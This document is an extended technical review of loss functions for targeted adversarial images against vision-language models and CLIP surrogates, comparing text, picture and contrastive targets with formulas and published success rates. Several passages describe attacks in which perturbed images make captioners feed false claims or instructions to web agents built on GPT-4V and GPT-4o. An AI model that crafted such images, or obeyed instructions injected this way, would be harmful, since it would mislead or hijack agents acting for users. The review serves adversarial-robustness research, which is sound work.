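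Schlarmann and Hein counted keywords instead of exact matches and required that none appear in the earlier turns, so their rates aren't comparable with those of Luo or Bailey. Still, the experiment shows that a sum of cross-entropy terms can express a conditional goal, in which the model gives a chosen answer on one topic and behaves normally elsewhere. The attack also worked for a target that recommends a nonexistent "Apple iCar", and the models often invented reasons to buy it.

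### Matching a whole distribution

So far the target has always been text, which gives a probability of 1 to one token at each position. Cross-entropy also accepts a full distribution $q$ over the vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{CE}(q, p) = -\sum_{v} q_v \log p_v.$$

The gradient with respect to the logits becomes $p - q$, so it reaches zero when the model's distribution $p$ equals the target distribution $q$. The lowest possible loss is no longer zero. If $q$ gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a perfect match has a loss of 0.61.

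Bailey and colleagues used this for what they call Prompt Matching. In their example, an image makes LLaVA respond as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. Writing thousands of sample answers consistent with this false claim would be laborious, but a written instruction can make the model answer this way. They therefore put the instruction before each context, recorded the model's output distributions, and trained an image to reproduce them without the instruction.

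Recording only the resulting text would have lost most of the signal. For a question about the capital of the United States, the instruction does not change the answer, so an image that has no effect already produces the right text. The instruction may still shift many probabilities slightly, and the optimiser can match these shifts even in contexts unrelated to Paris or Rome.

The attack was much harder than forcing a fixed sentence, even though the loss can specify the goal exactly. Bailey and colleagues marked the answers to 20 questions by hand. The attack succeeded in 5% of cases at 8/255, 40% at 32/255 and 85% with no limit on the perturbation. Giving the instruction as text worked in 100% of cases. With the best images, LLaVA did more than repeat the instruction. When asked which river runs beside the tower, it named the Tiber. The sample is small, but the gap between 5% and the 99%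 for a fixed sentence at the same budget is too large to be due to chance.

### Captions that describe nothing in the picture

A captioning model removes much of the uncertainty about prompts, because the system that calls it can use the same input format every time. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, attacked such a model inside web agents, programs that carry out a user's tasks on web pages. In some of these agents an open captioner turns the images on a page into text for a closed language model. The attacker controls one image, such as a product photo, and holds the captioner's weights. With $z$ for the target text and $\pi$ for the captioner, the objective is

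$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \log \pi(z \mid x + \delta),$$

which is the token-by-token loss with its sign reversed. Wu and colleagues solved it with PGD and a budget of 16/256.

They found that 92% of the resulting captions conveyed the target content. By their definition, a caption counts if an agent that followed it perfectly would carry out the attacker's goal, so the figure allows for small deviations in wording. They also list twelve example targets, eleven of which the captioner reproduced exactly. Twelve selected examples can't establish how often the attack produces an exact match, but they show the range of text it can produce.

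Two of the examples are ordinary captions, "a painting that shows the sea" and "a blue dirt bike parked in the grass". Others begin like captions and then add a false claim about the listing, for instance that a jet ski is the cheapest item on the page. One gives a different name for the seller. Several are instructions to the agent that don't describe an image. The longest of these has more than 100 words and includes two numbered cases, and the captioner reproduced it exactly. The single failure was also a long instruction.

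The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so even a text that a captioner would never write about a clean photo has a finite loss (apart from rounding) and a gradient that can be followed to make it more likely. Long targets are probably easier to reach than their length suggests when they are fluent. With teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the target tokens before it, and ordinary grammar makes many of those predictions easy. The image then mainly has to raise the probability of the opening tokens and of the few later ones where the text could continue differently.

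The target can therefore be any string that the model's tokens can form, whether or not a picture could illustrate it. The loss is a sum over tokens for a seller's name, a car that was never built or a command to another program, just as it is for a description of the sea. The attacker has to choose the exact words, however, because the loss has no term for other sentences with the same meaning.

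## Similarity to a target text or a target picture

An attacker whose surrogate is CLIP usually measures progress by the cosine similarity between the embedding of the attacked image and the embedding of a target. The target can be a text $t$ or another picture $x_{\text{tar}}$. With $E_I$ for CLIP's image encoder and $E_T$ for its text encoder, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\cos\big(E_I(x_{\text{adv}}),\, E_T(t)\big), \qquad L_{\text{picture}} = -\cos\big(E_I(x_{\text{adv}}),\, E_I(x_{\text{tar}})\big).$$

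Both losses are positive-only, meaning they reward similarity to the target but, unlike contrastive losses, have no term for unwanted content. Neither includes a prompt, because CLIP encodes the image by itself, so an attacker doesn't have to guess what the user will ask.

### The gradient of a cosine

Write $e$ for the image's embedding, $u = e/\|e\|$ for its direction and $v$ for a target embedding of length one. The cosine is $c = e \cdot v / \|e\|$, and the quotient rule gives its gradient with respect to $e$:

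$$\nabla_e\, c = \frac{v}{\|e\|} - \frac{(e \cdot v)\, e}{\|e\|^3} = \frac{v - c\,u}{\|e\|}.$$

The vector $c\,u$ is the part of the target along the image's direction. Subtracting it leaves the part at right angles to $u$, so a small step along the gradient turns the embedding toward the target without lengthening it. A plain inner product would have the gradient $v$ instead, and an optimiser could increase it just by lengthening an embedding that already points partly toward the target.

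The length of $v - c\,u$ is $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$, the sine of the angle between image and target. It is 0.99 at a cosine of 0.14, 0.82 at 0.57 and 0.44 at 0.9. In the three-class example of cross-entropy, the pull on the target's logit fell by a factor of about 28 as the attack succeeded. The pull of a cosine would fall that far only if the cosine passed 0.999, and image–text attacks don't come near that value. The size of the pull matters mainly when an attacker adds up the gradients of several surrogates. With a cosine loss, a surrogate on which the attack is going well keeps most of its influence on the sum.

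The loss has no term for competing answers. If two target texts have almost the same embedding, the gradients toward them are also almost the same, and the finished image can favour one text over the other only by accident. The loss also leaves much of the image embedding $u$ unconstrained. At a cosine of 0.57, $u$ is still about 55 degrees from the target, and two thirds of its squared length lies in directions that the loss does not restrict.

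### Text targets and picture targets on six models

Zhao and colleagues compared the two losses on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They paired each photograph with a random caption from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and used the caption as the target text. For the picture loss, they generated a target picture from the same caption with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. The picture loss needs no gradients from the generator, so the target could also come from a closed image service or be a real photograph. PGD ran for 100 steps at a budget of 8/255 and took about 0.6 seconds per image on CLIP ViT-B/32 with either loss.

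On the surrogates themselves, the text loss looked much the stronger:

| Similarity to the target text, measured on the surrogate | Clean photo | Picture drawn from the text | Picture-matched image | Text-matched image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP RN50 | 0.094 | 0.261 | 0.239 | 0.576 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.142 | 0.313 | 0.302 | 0.570 |
| BLIP | 0.138 | 0.286 | 0.277 | 0.679 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.037 | 0.302 | 0.294 | 0.502 |

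The picture-matched images scored almost as high as the pictures they imitated, even though their loss didn't include the text. The text-matched images scored far higher than any of these.

Zhao and colleagues then gave the images to six VLMs, asked "what is the content of this image?" and compared each answer with the target text. The score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two texts, averaged over the text encoders of five CLIP versions. This is an imperfect measure because the attack uses the same family of encoders. Unrelated answers also score well above zero, so the meaningful result is the increase over the clean photo's score.

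| Similarity of the answer to the target text | Clean photo | Text-matched image | Picture-matched image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 |

Picture matching scored higher on average than text matching on every model, but the results varied considerably. On MiniGPT-4, picture matching raised the score by 0.105 and text matching by only 0.026. On UniDiffuser, both losses worked, and the difference between them was small. Neither raised the score much on LLaVA or Img2Prompt, and on LLaVA the text-matched images scored slightly higher under two of the five encoders.

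The text-matching scores listed for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical to three decimals under all five encoders, which is unlikely for two different models. One of the rows is probably a copying error, and if it is BLIP's, the largest difference in the table is unreliable. The differences for MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 would still be in the same direction, unless the error is in BLIP-2's row.

Later work largely followed this result. For example, Guo, Pang and colleagues (2024) cite it in *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models* as their reason for matching adversarial pictures to target pictures.

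### Why text matching transferred badly

Zhao and colleagues attribute the reversal to overfitting, and the surrogate scores are consistent with that. On CLIP ViT-B/32, a picture that really shows the target caption's content scores 0.313, while the text-matched image scores 0.570. The text-matched image can hardly show that content better than the picture does, so its higher score must come from some peculiarity in how this encoder compares images with texts, and a victim model may not share it. Calling this overfitting doesn't explain what the peculiarity is.

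One candidate is the modality gap, the difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured it in CLIP on 5,000 photographs and their captions. The gap had a length of 0.82, with the embeddings on a sphere of radius 1. Embeddings of the same type were also close together, with an average cosine of 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two captions, regardless of subject.

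Given these averages, the text loss could fall without the image acquiring any of the target's content. If many vectors of length one have an average cosine of 0.51, their mean has a squared length of 0.51 and a length of 0.71. About half of a typical caption's embedding, by squared length, is therefore common to all captions. An image whose embedding pointed exactly along this common part would have an average cosine of 0.71 with captions in general. That is higher than the text-matched images reached, even though the embedding would contain nothing specific to any particular caption.

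A picture target offers much less of this, because the attacked image is also a picture and starts with most of the large part that pictures have in common. By a rough calculation from Liang and colleagues' averages, about half of the squared length of $v - c\,u$ lies along the group averages at the start of an attack with a text target, compared with about a sixth with a picture target. The same averages imply a cosine of about 0.15 between an unrelated image and text, close to the 0.14 that Zhao and colleagues measured, so the two sets of figures seem to describe the same geometry.

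This calculation concerns the embedding space, and small pixel changes may not be able to move an image's embedding toward the texts' common direction. An easy test would be to check whether the text-matched images also become more similar to captions other than their targets. Zhao and colleagues do not report this test.

Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues argue that it exists before training, because a randomly initialised encoder maps all its inputs into a narrow cone and two encoders start with different cones. Contrastive training at a low temperature then keeps the cones apart. When the researchers moved CLIP's image and text embeddings toward each other, the training loss rose. When they trained a small model that started with almost no gap (0.04), the gap grew to 0.75. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap remains even after removing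 the other suspected causes, and attributes it to contrastive training alone. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists further proposals, including insufficient training and training data in which images and texts carry different amounts of information. An attacker faces the same gap whichever explanation is right. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes it as pronounced in models of this type.

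Zhao and colleagues had a different reason for trying picture targets. They cited *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022), which found that CLIP often treats a caption as an unordered collection of words. If so, a text target loses the relations between the things it names. But this can't explain most of the reversal. An attack that got the right objects in the wrong arrangement would still produce answers with the right nouns, and these should score well above answers for a clean photo. MiniGPT-4's answers scored 0.443 for text-matched images and 0.417 for clean ones, so the objects themselves were mostly missing.

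A later experiment suggests that much of the trouble came from relying on one encoder. In *Text-Guided Gradient Refinement*, Huang, Luo and colleagues attacked GPT-4o using three CLIP models as joint surrogates, a budget of 16/255 and 300 steps. Text targets succeeded in 74% of cases and picture targets in 82%. The paper describes 200 images, but all its success rates are even whole percentages, which would be an unlikely coincidence with 200 images and suggests a test set of 50. If so, the gap between the two losses is four images. Wu and colleagues used four CLIP encoders and no target pictures, and got GPT-4V to write a caption equivalent to the target in 46% of cases even when they left out their usual negative text.

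Each of the CLIP models in these experiments presumably has a modality gap, so the gap alone doesn't make a text target fail. A perturbation may still exploit the gap when it is optimized against only one encoder. Adding surrogates makes that harder, because a change that moves an image toward the region of the text embeddings in one model may not do so in another. The comparison across papers is loose, since they also differ in budget, victim models and test of success.

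### What a generated picture adds

A target picture always contains details that its caption doesn't specify. A picture generated from "a photo of a dog" shows a particular breed and background, and the picture loss rewards the attacked image for matching those as well. Huang and colleagues show two cases in which this went wrong, with the victim model picking up something like the background and missing the main object. When the target was a loaded luggage cart, the victim's caption for the picture-matched image described a sailboat mast and a distorted cityscape. When the target was a red fire hydrant with vehicles behind it, the caption described industrial pipes and a fence in an urban setting.

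Huang and colleagues measured how often the two targets conflict by computing the cosine between their gradients at each step of an attack that used a mixture of both. A negative cosine means that a small step toward the picture moves the image away from the text. The cosine was negative for 15.5% of 200 images at the first step, 76.5% at step 150 and 83.5% at step 299. The researchers suggest that the picture gradient first adds broad content, which the text shares, and later adds textures and other fine detail.

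The modality gap could also explain the late conflict. Once the image shows the target's content, the text loss can fall further mainly by moving the embedding out of the region where images lie, which raises the picture loss. Both explanations could be true, and the angle between the gradients doesn't distinguish them.

In practice the mixture helped. With a weight of 0.7 on the picture gradient $g_I$ and 0.3 on the text gradient $g_T$, success on GPT-4o rose to 92%. Huang and colleagues then removed from the picture gradient whatever directly opposed the text gradient. When the inner product of the two is negative, they replace $g_I$ by

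$$g_I - \frac{g_I \cdot g_T}{\|g_T\|^2}\, g_T,$$

which is at right angles to $g_T$, and then mix as before. This brought success to 96%. The ten points from mixing are reasonable evidence that the text contributes something the picture lacks. The last four points could be two images out of 50.

### Comparing the victim's answer with the target

Both losses judge an image by its embedding on a surrogate. If the attacker may query the victim, there is a more direct measure, which is how close the victim's own answer comes to the target text. Zhao and colleagues used this as a second stage. Writing $a(x)$ for the victim's answer to image $x$, they maximise

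$$S(x) = \cos\big(E_T(a(x)),\, E_T(t)\big).$$

Two texts are compared here, so the modality gap plays no part, and there is no transfer to worry about because the victim itself supplies the answer. What's missing is a gradient, since the victim returns only words. Zhao and colleagues estimate one by adding $N$ small random perturbations $\delta_n$ to the image, asking the victim about each result and weighting each perturbation by how much it improved the score:

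$$\nabla_x S(x) \approx \frac{1}{N\sigma} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[S(x + \sigma\delta_n) - S(x)\big]\, \delta_n,$$

where $\sigma$ sets the size of the perturbations. One that leaves the answer unchanged contributes nothing, which makes the starting point important. They began with the picture-matched image and used 100 queries per estimate.

The second stage raised the score on all six models. LLaVA, which the surrogate attacks had hardly affected, went from 0.400 to 0.542, and Img2Prompt went from 0.476 to 0.791. Both models were therefore vulnerable to a perturbation of 8/255, but the picture loss had failed to find one that worked on them. On UniDiffuser, a suitable combination of the two stages beat either one alone at the same total budget. However, the second stage needs hundreds of queries for each image, which a service could notice or refuse, and it optimises almost the same quantity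 that the results table reports.

### What such a target can say

Cross-entropy can target any string of tokens, unlike a similarity loss. Wu and colleagues list thirteen of the target texts they used with CLIP. Nearly all describe something that could be photographed, such as "a red chair", "a guitar", "a cat sitting on the floor" or "a person riding a bull". One, 'text "Pittsburgh"', describes a word appearing in the picture. They don't give a success rate for each target, so the list is evidence only of what experienced attackers thought worth trying.

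The answers tend to keep the gist of a target and lose the particulars. Zhao and colleagues aimed one image at "A sea otter with a pearl earring", and the answer described a painting of a sea otter in a colourful hoodie. When the target was a painting of two mice in a study, MiniGPT-4 described two raccoons at a table with a book and a pen. Asked what feelings the picture might evoke, it again mentioned the raccoons, along with childhood memories of reading. The attacker gets a false scene that stays consistent under a new question, but has little control over the wording.

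**Word order and relations.** A good target embedding would have to distinguish "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse", although both contain the same words. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this by having models choose between an image's correct caption and a version with two parts swapped, so that guessing scores 50%. CLIP chose correctly 56% of the time for spatial relations, 61% for verbs and 62% when the swap exchanged attributes, as in "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". They also shuffled the words of all captions in a standard retrieval test, where a model must find the image that belongs to each caption, and most models lost little accuracy. They suggest that CLIP never learned the difference because its training task is retrieval, where word order seldom helps.

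BLIP did much better on attributes, at 88%, but gave the grass-eating-horse caption a probability of 81%. Changing the surrogate can therefore fix the problem for one kind of target but not for another.

CLIP's embeddings do contain information about which object has which colour. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, repeated the swap test on synthetic scenes with two objects and got 50% to 56%. They then trained linear classifiers on the image embeddings alone to name the colour of a given object. In scenes of coloured shapes, these were right 96% of the time, compared with 12% for guessing among the eight colours. On text embeddings the figure was 100%. The failure is in comparing an image with a text. The picture loss never makes that comparison, so picture targets have a real advantage when an attacker cares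 which object has which colour.

A target picture helps only if it shows the right relations. Yuksekgonul and colleagues note earlier findings that image generators with a CLIP text encoder have trouble with relations, so a generated target picture may already be wrong before the attack begins, but the attacker can look at it and replace it.

**Negation.** Text targets that say what is absent work even worse. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) found that CLIP's text embeddings barely distinguish captions that say an object is present from captions that say it is absent. Matching an image to "a street with no cars" therefore pulls it toward nearly the same place as matching it to "a street with cars". *Not Just What's There* (2026) points to the training data, where at most 0.7% of captions contain negation. As with word order, some of the information exists inside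 the model, and *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (Quantmeyer, 2024) located parts of the text encoder that process it. *HANCLIP* (2026) still describes many newer models as near chance on questions that depend on negation.

A picture can't express a negation either. A photograph of a street without cars is also a photograph without elephants, and it doesn't show which absence is meant. A target can avoid negation by describing a visible state, such as "an empty table", which is on Wu and colleagues' list.

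Their list also includes a count, "three adults", so they evidently considered a small number worth attempting. Koishigarina and colleagues cite earlier work in which CLIP's text encoder had difficulty with numerical and spatial reasoning, but the attack experiments don't test counts separately. Using a picture of three adults as the target would avoid the text encoder. Whether the victim model then outputs "three people" or just "a group" depends on how precisely the image embedding encodes their number, which nobody has measured in this setting.

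**Instructions and facts.** Wu and colleagues used commands and false claims against the captioner, but included none of them among their CLIP targets. CLIP's text encoder will return an embedding for such a sentence, and PGD will raise the image's similarity to it, but the encoder was trained on captions that accompany pictures, and a sentence like "The item is no longer available" doesn't describe anything with a particular appearance. The closest image would probably be a sign or screenshot containing those words.

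That suggests writing the words into a target picture, as with "Pittsburgh", but this depends on how well CLIP recognises text. In Liang and colleagues' tests, one version recognised digits in photographs of house numbers only 54% of the time, so a single familiar word is a much more reliable target than a sentence in which every word matters. Even a victim model that recognises the sentence may correctly describe the image as containing writing without following the instruction.

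## Contrastive losses: a target and what to avoid

A contrastive loss combines the pull toward a target with a push away from at least one other item. Wu and colleagues use a simple version in what they call the CLIP attack, which takes a target text and a negative text and maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\cos(u_i, a_i) - \cos(u_i, b_i)\Big].$$

Here $u_i$, $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the embeddings that the $i$-th of four CLIP models gives to the perturbed image, the target text and the negative text.

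The attacker writes the negative text by hand, apparently to name whatever in the original picture conflicts with the target. For the target "a white cellphone" it is "a black cellphone", and for "outside of the car" it is "interior". It can also be a list of words instead of a caption, such as "silver. blue. dark" for the target "a red vehicle". Four of the thirteen example targets, including "a cat sitting on the floor", have no negative text, so their loss is positive-only.

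### What the difference rewards

A little geometry, which is not from Wu and colleagues, shows how the negative text changes the goal. Take a single CLIP model and scale all three embeddings to length one. The two cosines then combine into one inner product:

$$\cos(u,a)-\cos(u,b) = u\cdot(a-b).$$

Suppose every text embedding contains the same offset $m$, so that $a = m + a'$ and $b = m + b'$. Then $a - b = a' - b'$, and the offset cancels. Because of the modality gap, an attack may be able to reduce a positive-only text loss just by moving the image embedding toward captions in general. With the contrastive loss, that move raises both cosines by about the same amount, so their difference stays nearly unchanged.

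The offset cancels only if the target and the negative are both texts or both images. With a text as the target and an image as the negative, $a - b$ would contain the whole modality gap, and the loss would push the optimized image's embedding away from the region where image embeddings lie.

The cost of subtracting $b$ is that the target itself is no longer the best place for the image's embedding. Among vectors of length one, $u\cdot(a-b)$ is largest when $u$ points along $a-b$. If the two texts are fairly similar, with $a \cdot b = 0.8$, this gives:

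| Image embedding | Cosine to target | Cosine to negative | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly at the target | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Along $a-b$ | 0.32 | −0.32 | 0.63 |

The optimum is at right angles to $a+b$, so it contains nothing that the two texts have in common. For the white and black phones, it would mean something like "white and not black", with no phone. The problem gets worse as the texts become more similar, and at $a \cdot b = 0.95$ the optimum has a cosine of only 0.16 to the target.

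Real attacks probably stay well short of this optimum. Zhao and colleagues measured average similarities of 0.31 for matching pairs and 0.14 for unrelated pairs. By these averages, a clean photo described by its negative text starts at a difference of about −0.17, and an ordinary picture of the target would score about +0.17. The budget also keeps the attacked image close to the original, which already shows a phone, although the loss does nothing to preserve the phone.

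One remedy is to subtract only part of the negative, maximising $u\cdot(a-\beta b)$ with $\beta$ below 1. At $\beta = 0.5$ and $a \cdot b = 0.8$, the optimum has a cosine of 0.89 to the target and 0.45 to the negative. But half of the shared offset stays in the loss, so reducing one fault brings back part of the other.

### Cross-entropy over a list of descriptions

The other common form of contrastive loss puts the similarities through a softmax. With $M$ negatives $b_1, \dots, b_M$ and a temperature $\tau$, it is

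$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(u,a)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(u,a)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\cos(u,b_j)/\tau}}.$$

This is a cross-entropy loss whose classes are the $M+1$ descriptions and whose logits are the cosines divided by the temperature. The target description has the label 1. An attacker would minimise the same loss to make a CLIP classifier over these descriptions choose the target.

Both losses are therefore cross-entropy, but the attacker applies it to different distributions. In a VLM, the distribution is over tokens, and through the product formula it covers every answer the model could write. Raising the target's probability lowers the total probability of all other answers, including ones the attacker never thought of. With CLIP, the distribution covers only the descriptions on the attacker's list, so a probability of 0.99 for "a white cellphone" against "a black cellphone" is no evidence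 that the image is closer to "a white cellphone" than to "a bar of soap".

The gradient has the same form as for a chosen class in a classifier. With $p$ for the target's probability and $p_j$ for that of negative $j$,

$$\nabla L = -\frac{1-p}{\tau}\Big(\nabla\cos(u,a) - \sum_{j} w_j \nabla\cos(u,b_j)\Big), \qquad w_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p}.$$

With a single negative, its weight is 1 and the bracket is the gradient of Wu and colleagues' difference. The factor in front of the bracket is positive, so PGD's sign step removes it. With one encoder, one negative and no momentum, the two losses therefore change the pixels identically at any temperature, apart from rounding.

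With several negatives, the temperature determines how much weight each one gets. Suppose the image has cosines of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 to three negatives. At a temperature of 0.01, the first gets over 99% of the weight, and the loss behaves much like Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, which subtracts only the highest score among the other classes. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, so the loss in effect subtracts the average of the three cosines.

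With several surrogates, the factor $1-p$ no longer cancels, because each model has its own. At a temperature of 0.01, a cosine lead of 0.05 over a single negative gives the target a probability of 0.993, so the factor is 0.007. If the target trails by 0.05 on a second surrogate, that surrogate's factor is 0.993, about 150 times as large. Nearly all of the softmax form's gradient therefore comes from the encoders the attack has not yet fooled. The difference form keeps raising the lead on every encoder, including those where the target is far ahead. The two forms also behave differently under momentum if the attack adds up gradients without rescaling them, since the softmax gradients shrink as the attack succeeds.

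It is unclear which behaviour transfers better. The softmax form keeps an easy surrogate from dominating, but it also stops increasing the margin on that surrogate, and a larger margin might be what makes the image transfer to a different model.

### The CLIP attack on GPT-4V

Wu and colleagues removed parts of their attack one at a time and counted how often GPT-4V wrote a caption equivalent to the target text:

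| Version of the attack | Captions matching the target |
| --- | --- |
| Full loss, four CLIP models | 71% |
| No negative text, four CLIP models | 46% |
| Negative text, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels alone | 31% |
| Negative text, ViT-B/16 alone | 23% |
| Negative text, ViT-L/14 alone | 20% |
| Negative text, ViT-B/32 alone | 9% |

Using several encoders adds at least 40 points, compared with 25 for the negative text. A negative text evidently does not stop a perturbation from overfitting to one encoder.

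Wu and colleagues hypothesize that the negative text helps by moving the image away from its original meaning. The cancelled offset would explain the gain equally well. An easy test would be to use a negative text unrelated to the picture, such as "a bowl of soup" for a photo of a phone, which would cancel the offset just as well without pushing the image away from anything it shows. The ablation did not include such a run.

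The attack also succeeded more often when Wu and colleagues optimised the perturbation at 180 pixels than at larger sizes. They attribute this to overfitting, since a larger image gives the optimiser more values to adjust. Showing the finished image to GPT-4V at a different size made little difference.

The 71% applies to an image shown to the model on its own. In the web agents that Wu and colleagues attacked, the image is a small part of a page. When an agent built on GPT-4o first captioned each image separately, 38% of the captions contained the attacker's content, and the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 19% of tasks. Without the captioning step, the agent saw the image only within a screenshot and carried out the attacker's goal in 10% of tasks.

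To find out why, they placed an attacked image beside three clean ones on a blank background and asked the model to pick the image that fitted the target text:

| Size of the image within the screenshot | With text describing the original image | No other text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 256 pixels wide out of 512 | 38% | 55% |
| 256 pixels wide out of 2048 | 33% | 40% |
| 128 pixels wide out of 512 | 22% | 45% |
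| 128 pixels wide out of 2048 | 13% | 29% |

Text on the page that describes the original image lowers success at every size. The negative text can weaken the original content in the image, but the text on the page still describes that content, and no loss on the image's embedding can change the page's text.

### Other positives and negatives

Instead of a single name such as "a black cellphone", the negatives can be a list of class names, as in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025). Its method, UnivIntruder, searches for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that should push any image toward the target class. The attacked models are mostly ordinary image classifiers, and the attacker knows the names of their classes. The loss takes the softmax form, with the target's name as the positive and all the other names as negatives.

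UnivIntruder also replaces embeddings with changes in embeddings. Let $x$ be a photo from a public collection, $y$ its label and $y_t$ the target class. The method compares

$$D_x = E_I(x_{\text{adv}}) - E_I(x) \quad\text{with}\quad D_t = E_T(y_t) - E_T(y),$$

and does the same for each negative class. The image should change in the way that the text changes when one label replaces the other. Xu and colleagues introduced this to remove biases in the photo collection. If all the photos have a slight blue tint, the tint affects both image embeddings and largely disappears from their difference.

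In *AnyAttack*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) train a network to turn the embedding of a target picture into a perturbation in one pass. During training, they add each perturbation to unrelated photos. For each target, the loss treats the image made for it as the positive and the images made for other targets in the batch as negatives. The softmax therefore runs over attacked images instead of descriptions, and the loss has no term for the photo's original content.

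A network trained this way needs negatives because it could otherwise ignore its input and always push toward the average picture. This problem does not arise when an attacker optimises one image at a time. Liang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.47 between pictures, so this strategy could reach a cosine of up to about 0.69 with its targets, on average. With the contrastive loss it does no better than chance, because the attacked images would match every target equally well. Zhang and colleagues lower the temperature from 1 to 0.07 over the first 10,000 of 520,000 training steps, so the loss first treats the negatives almost equally and later concentrates on the most confusable ones.

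Xie, Bie and colleagues, in *Chain of Attack*, return to the difference form but combine image and text embeddings. The positive is a weighted sum of the embeddings of a target picture and its text, and the negative is the same sum for the clean photo and its caption. At every step, an open captioning model describes the current attacked image, and the attack mixes that caption's embedding with the image's. A constant $\beta$ weights the negative, with the trade-off worked out above. The published formula also takes the absolute value of the weighted difference. The absolute value is probably a notation error, because maximising it would drive the image away from the target whenever the difference is negative.

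*VCP-Attack*, by Zhao, Du and colleagues, uses the most elaborate of these losses. They take 50 pictures of the target content as positives and 50 pictures of the original content as negatives, and compute the loss on eight surrogates related to CLIP. Before comparing embeddings, they keep only the ten directions in which the embeddings of the attacked image and the reference pictures vary most. These directions were much more similar across surrogates than the directions with the least variation, which suggests that a loss limited to them should depend less on any one encoder. The loss also concentrates on the negatives currently most similar to the attacked image.

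All of these methods compare texts with texts, pictures with pictures, or mixtures with mixtures in the same proportions, so an offset shared by one kind of embedding can cancel in each of them. Their ablations put very different values on the negative term:

| Method and test | Without negatives | With negatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP attack, GPT-4V captions | 46% | 71% |
| UnivIntruder, four types of CIFAR-10 classifier | 65–84% | 93–99% |
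| UnivIntruder, four types of ImageNet classifier | 14–25% | 63–85% |
| AnyAttack, average retrieval score on CLIP ViT-B/16 | 25.8% | 35.9% |
| Chain of Attack, UniDiffuser's answers | 91.7% | 94.2% |
| VCP-Attack, captions from seven open VLMs | 86.2% | 94.2% |

### Why the gains differ so much

UnivIntruder reports the largest gains, in a test that suits the contrastive loss unusually well. The classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, and the attacker uses the other labels on that list as negatives. On ImageNet the target was "hen", which has similar labels such as "rooster" and "partridge", so an attack that only pulls toward "hen" can easily produce one of those instead. Even with the negatives, the target ranked first in only 69.7% of cases, but it was among the top five in 95.5%.

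Nearly any class names seem to work as negatives, so close rivals can't be the whole explanation. Xu and colleagues tested a possible defence by adding 1,000 irrelevant class names to the attacker's list. Their published loss has no temperature, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1, so all negatives get similar weights. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the nine real rivals would then get around 1% of the negatives' total weight, and at most about 6%. The attack still succeeded 96% to 99% of the time on the three types of classifier tested. Removing the negatives altogether had cut success to between 65% and 81% on the same types.

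The use of differences may explain this. If the texts "dog", "ship" and "truck" are equally similar to one another, their embeddings form an equilateral triangle. The directions from "dog" to "ship" and from "dog" to "truck" are then 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, because they share the movement away from "dog". Without negatives, a perturbation can therefore lower the loss by making dogs look less like dogs, without adding anything of a ship. Negatives remove that benefit because moving away from "dog" raises the similarity to every class on the list. If this account is right, the negatives in UnivIntruder keep the attack from merely destroying the original content. Wu and colleagues propose nearly the opposite role for their negative text, although in both cases the subtraction would cancel a part that all the texts share.

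Xu and colleagues' other ablations show that negatives alone are far from sufficient. Without the random rotations, shifts and patches they apply to the images during optimisation, success on ImageNet fell to between 0.4% and 11.5%, even with all the negatives in place. They also ran Weng and colleagues' attack with CLIP as the surrogate classifier, and its success rate averaged 9.4%, compared with 69.7% for UnivIntruder.

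The contrastive term adds only a small gain in Chain of Attack, partly because UniDiffuser's answers had already lost the original content in 98.7% of cases before Xie and colleagues added it, so pushing the image further from that content could hardly help. They started from Zhao and colleagues' picture matching, which alone removed the original content in 90.0% of cases. The result might differ on LLaVA-7B, where picture matching removed it in only 4.7% of cases and the complete method in 28.4%, but the ablation covers only UniDiffuser.

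The negative term may also add less when the target is a picture than when it is text, because a positive-only picture loss leaves less of a common offset to exploit. The table fits this prediction, with gains of 2.5 points for Chain of Attack, 8 for VCP-Attack and 25 for the CLIP attack. But the experiments also differ in their victims, surrogates and tests of success, so the pattern is only suggestive.

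In the VCP-Attack ablation, the gain in success rate from using negatives ranged from about 5 points on the two models that were easiest to fool without them to more than 11 on InternVL3-78B. The ablation removed a margin term along with the negatives, so these figures reflect both. The test also favours a loss that removes the original content, because a language model classifies each caption as closer to the original or to the target. Picking negatives at random from the 50 pictures gave 93.7% success, nearly as high as concentrating on the most similar ones. Temperature also had little effect, with success between 93.4% and 94.2% for values from 0.05 to 0.5.

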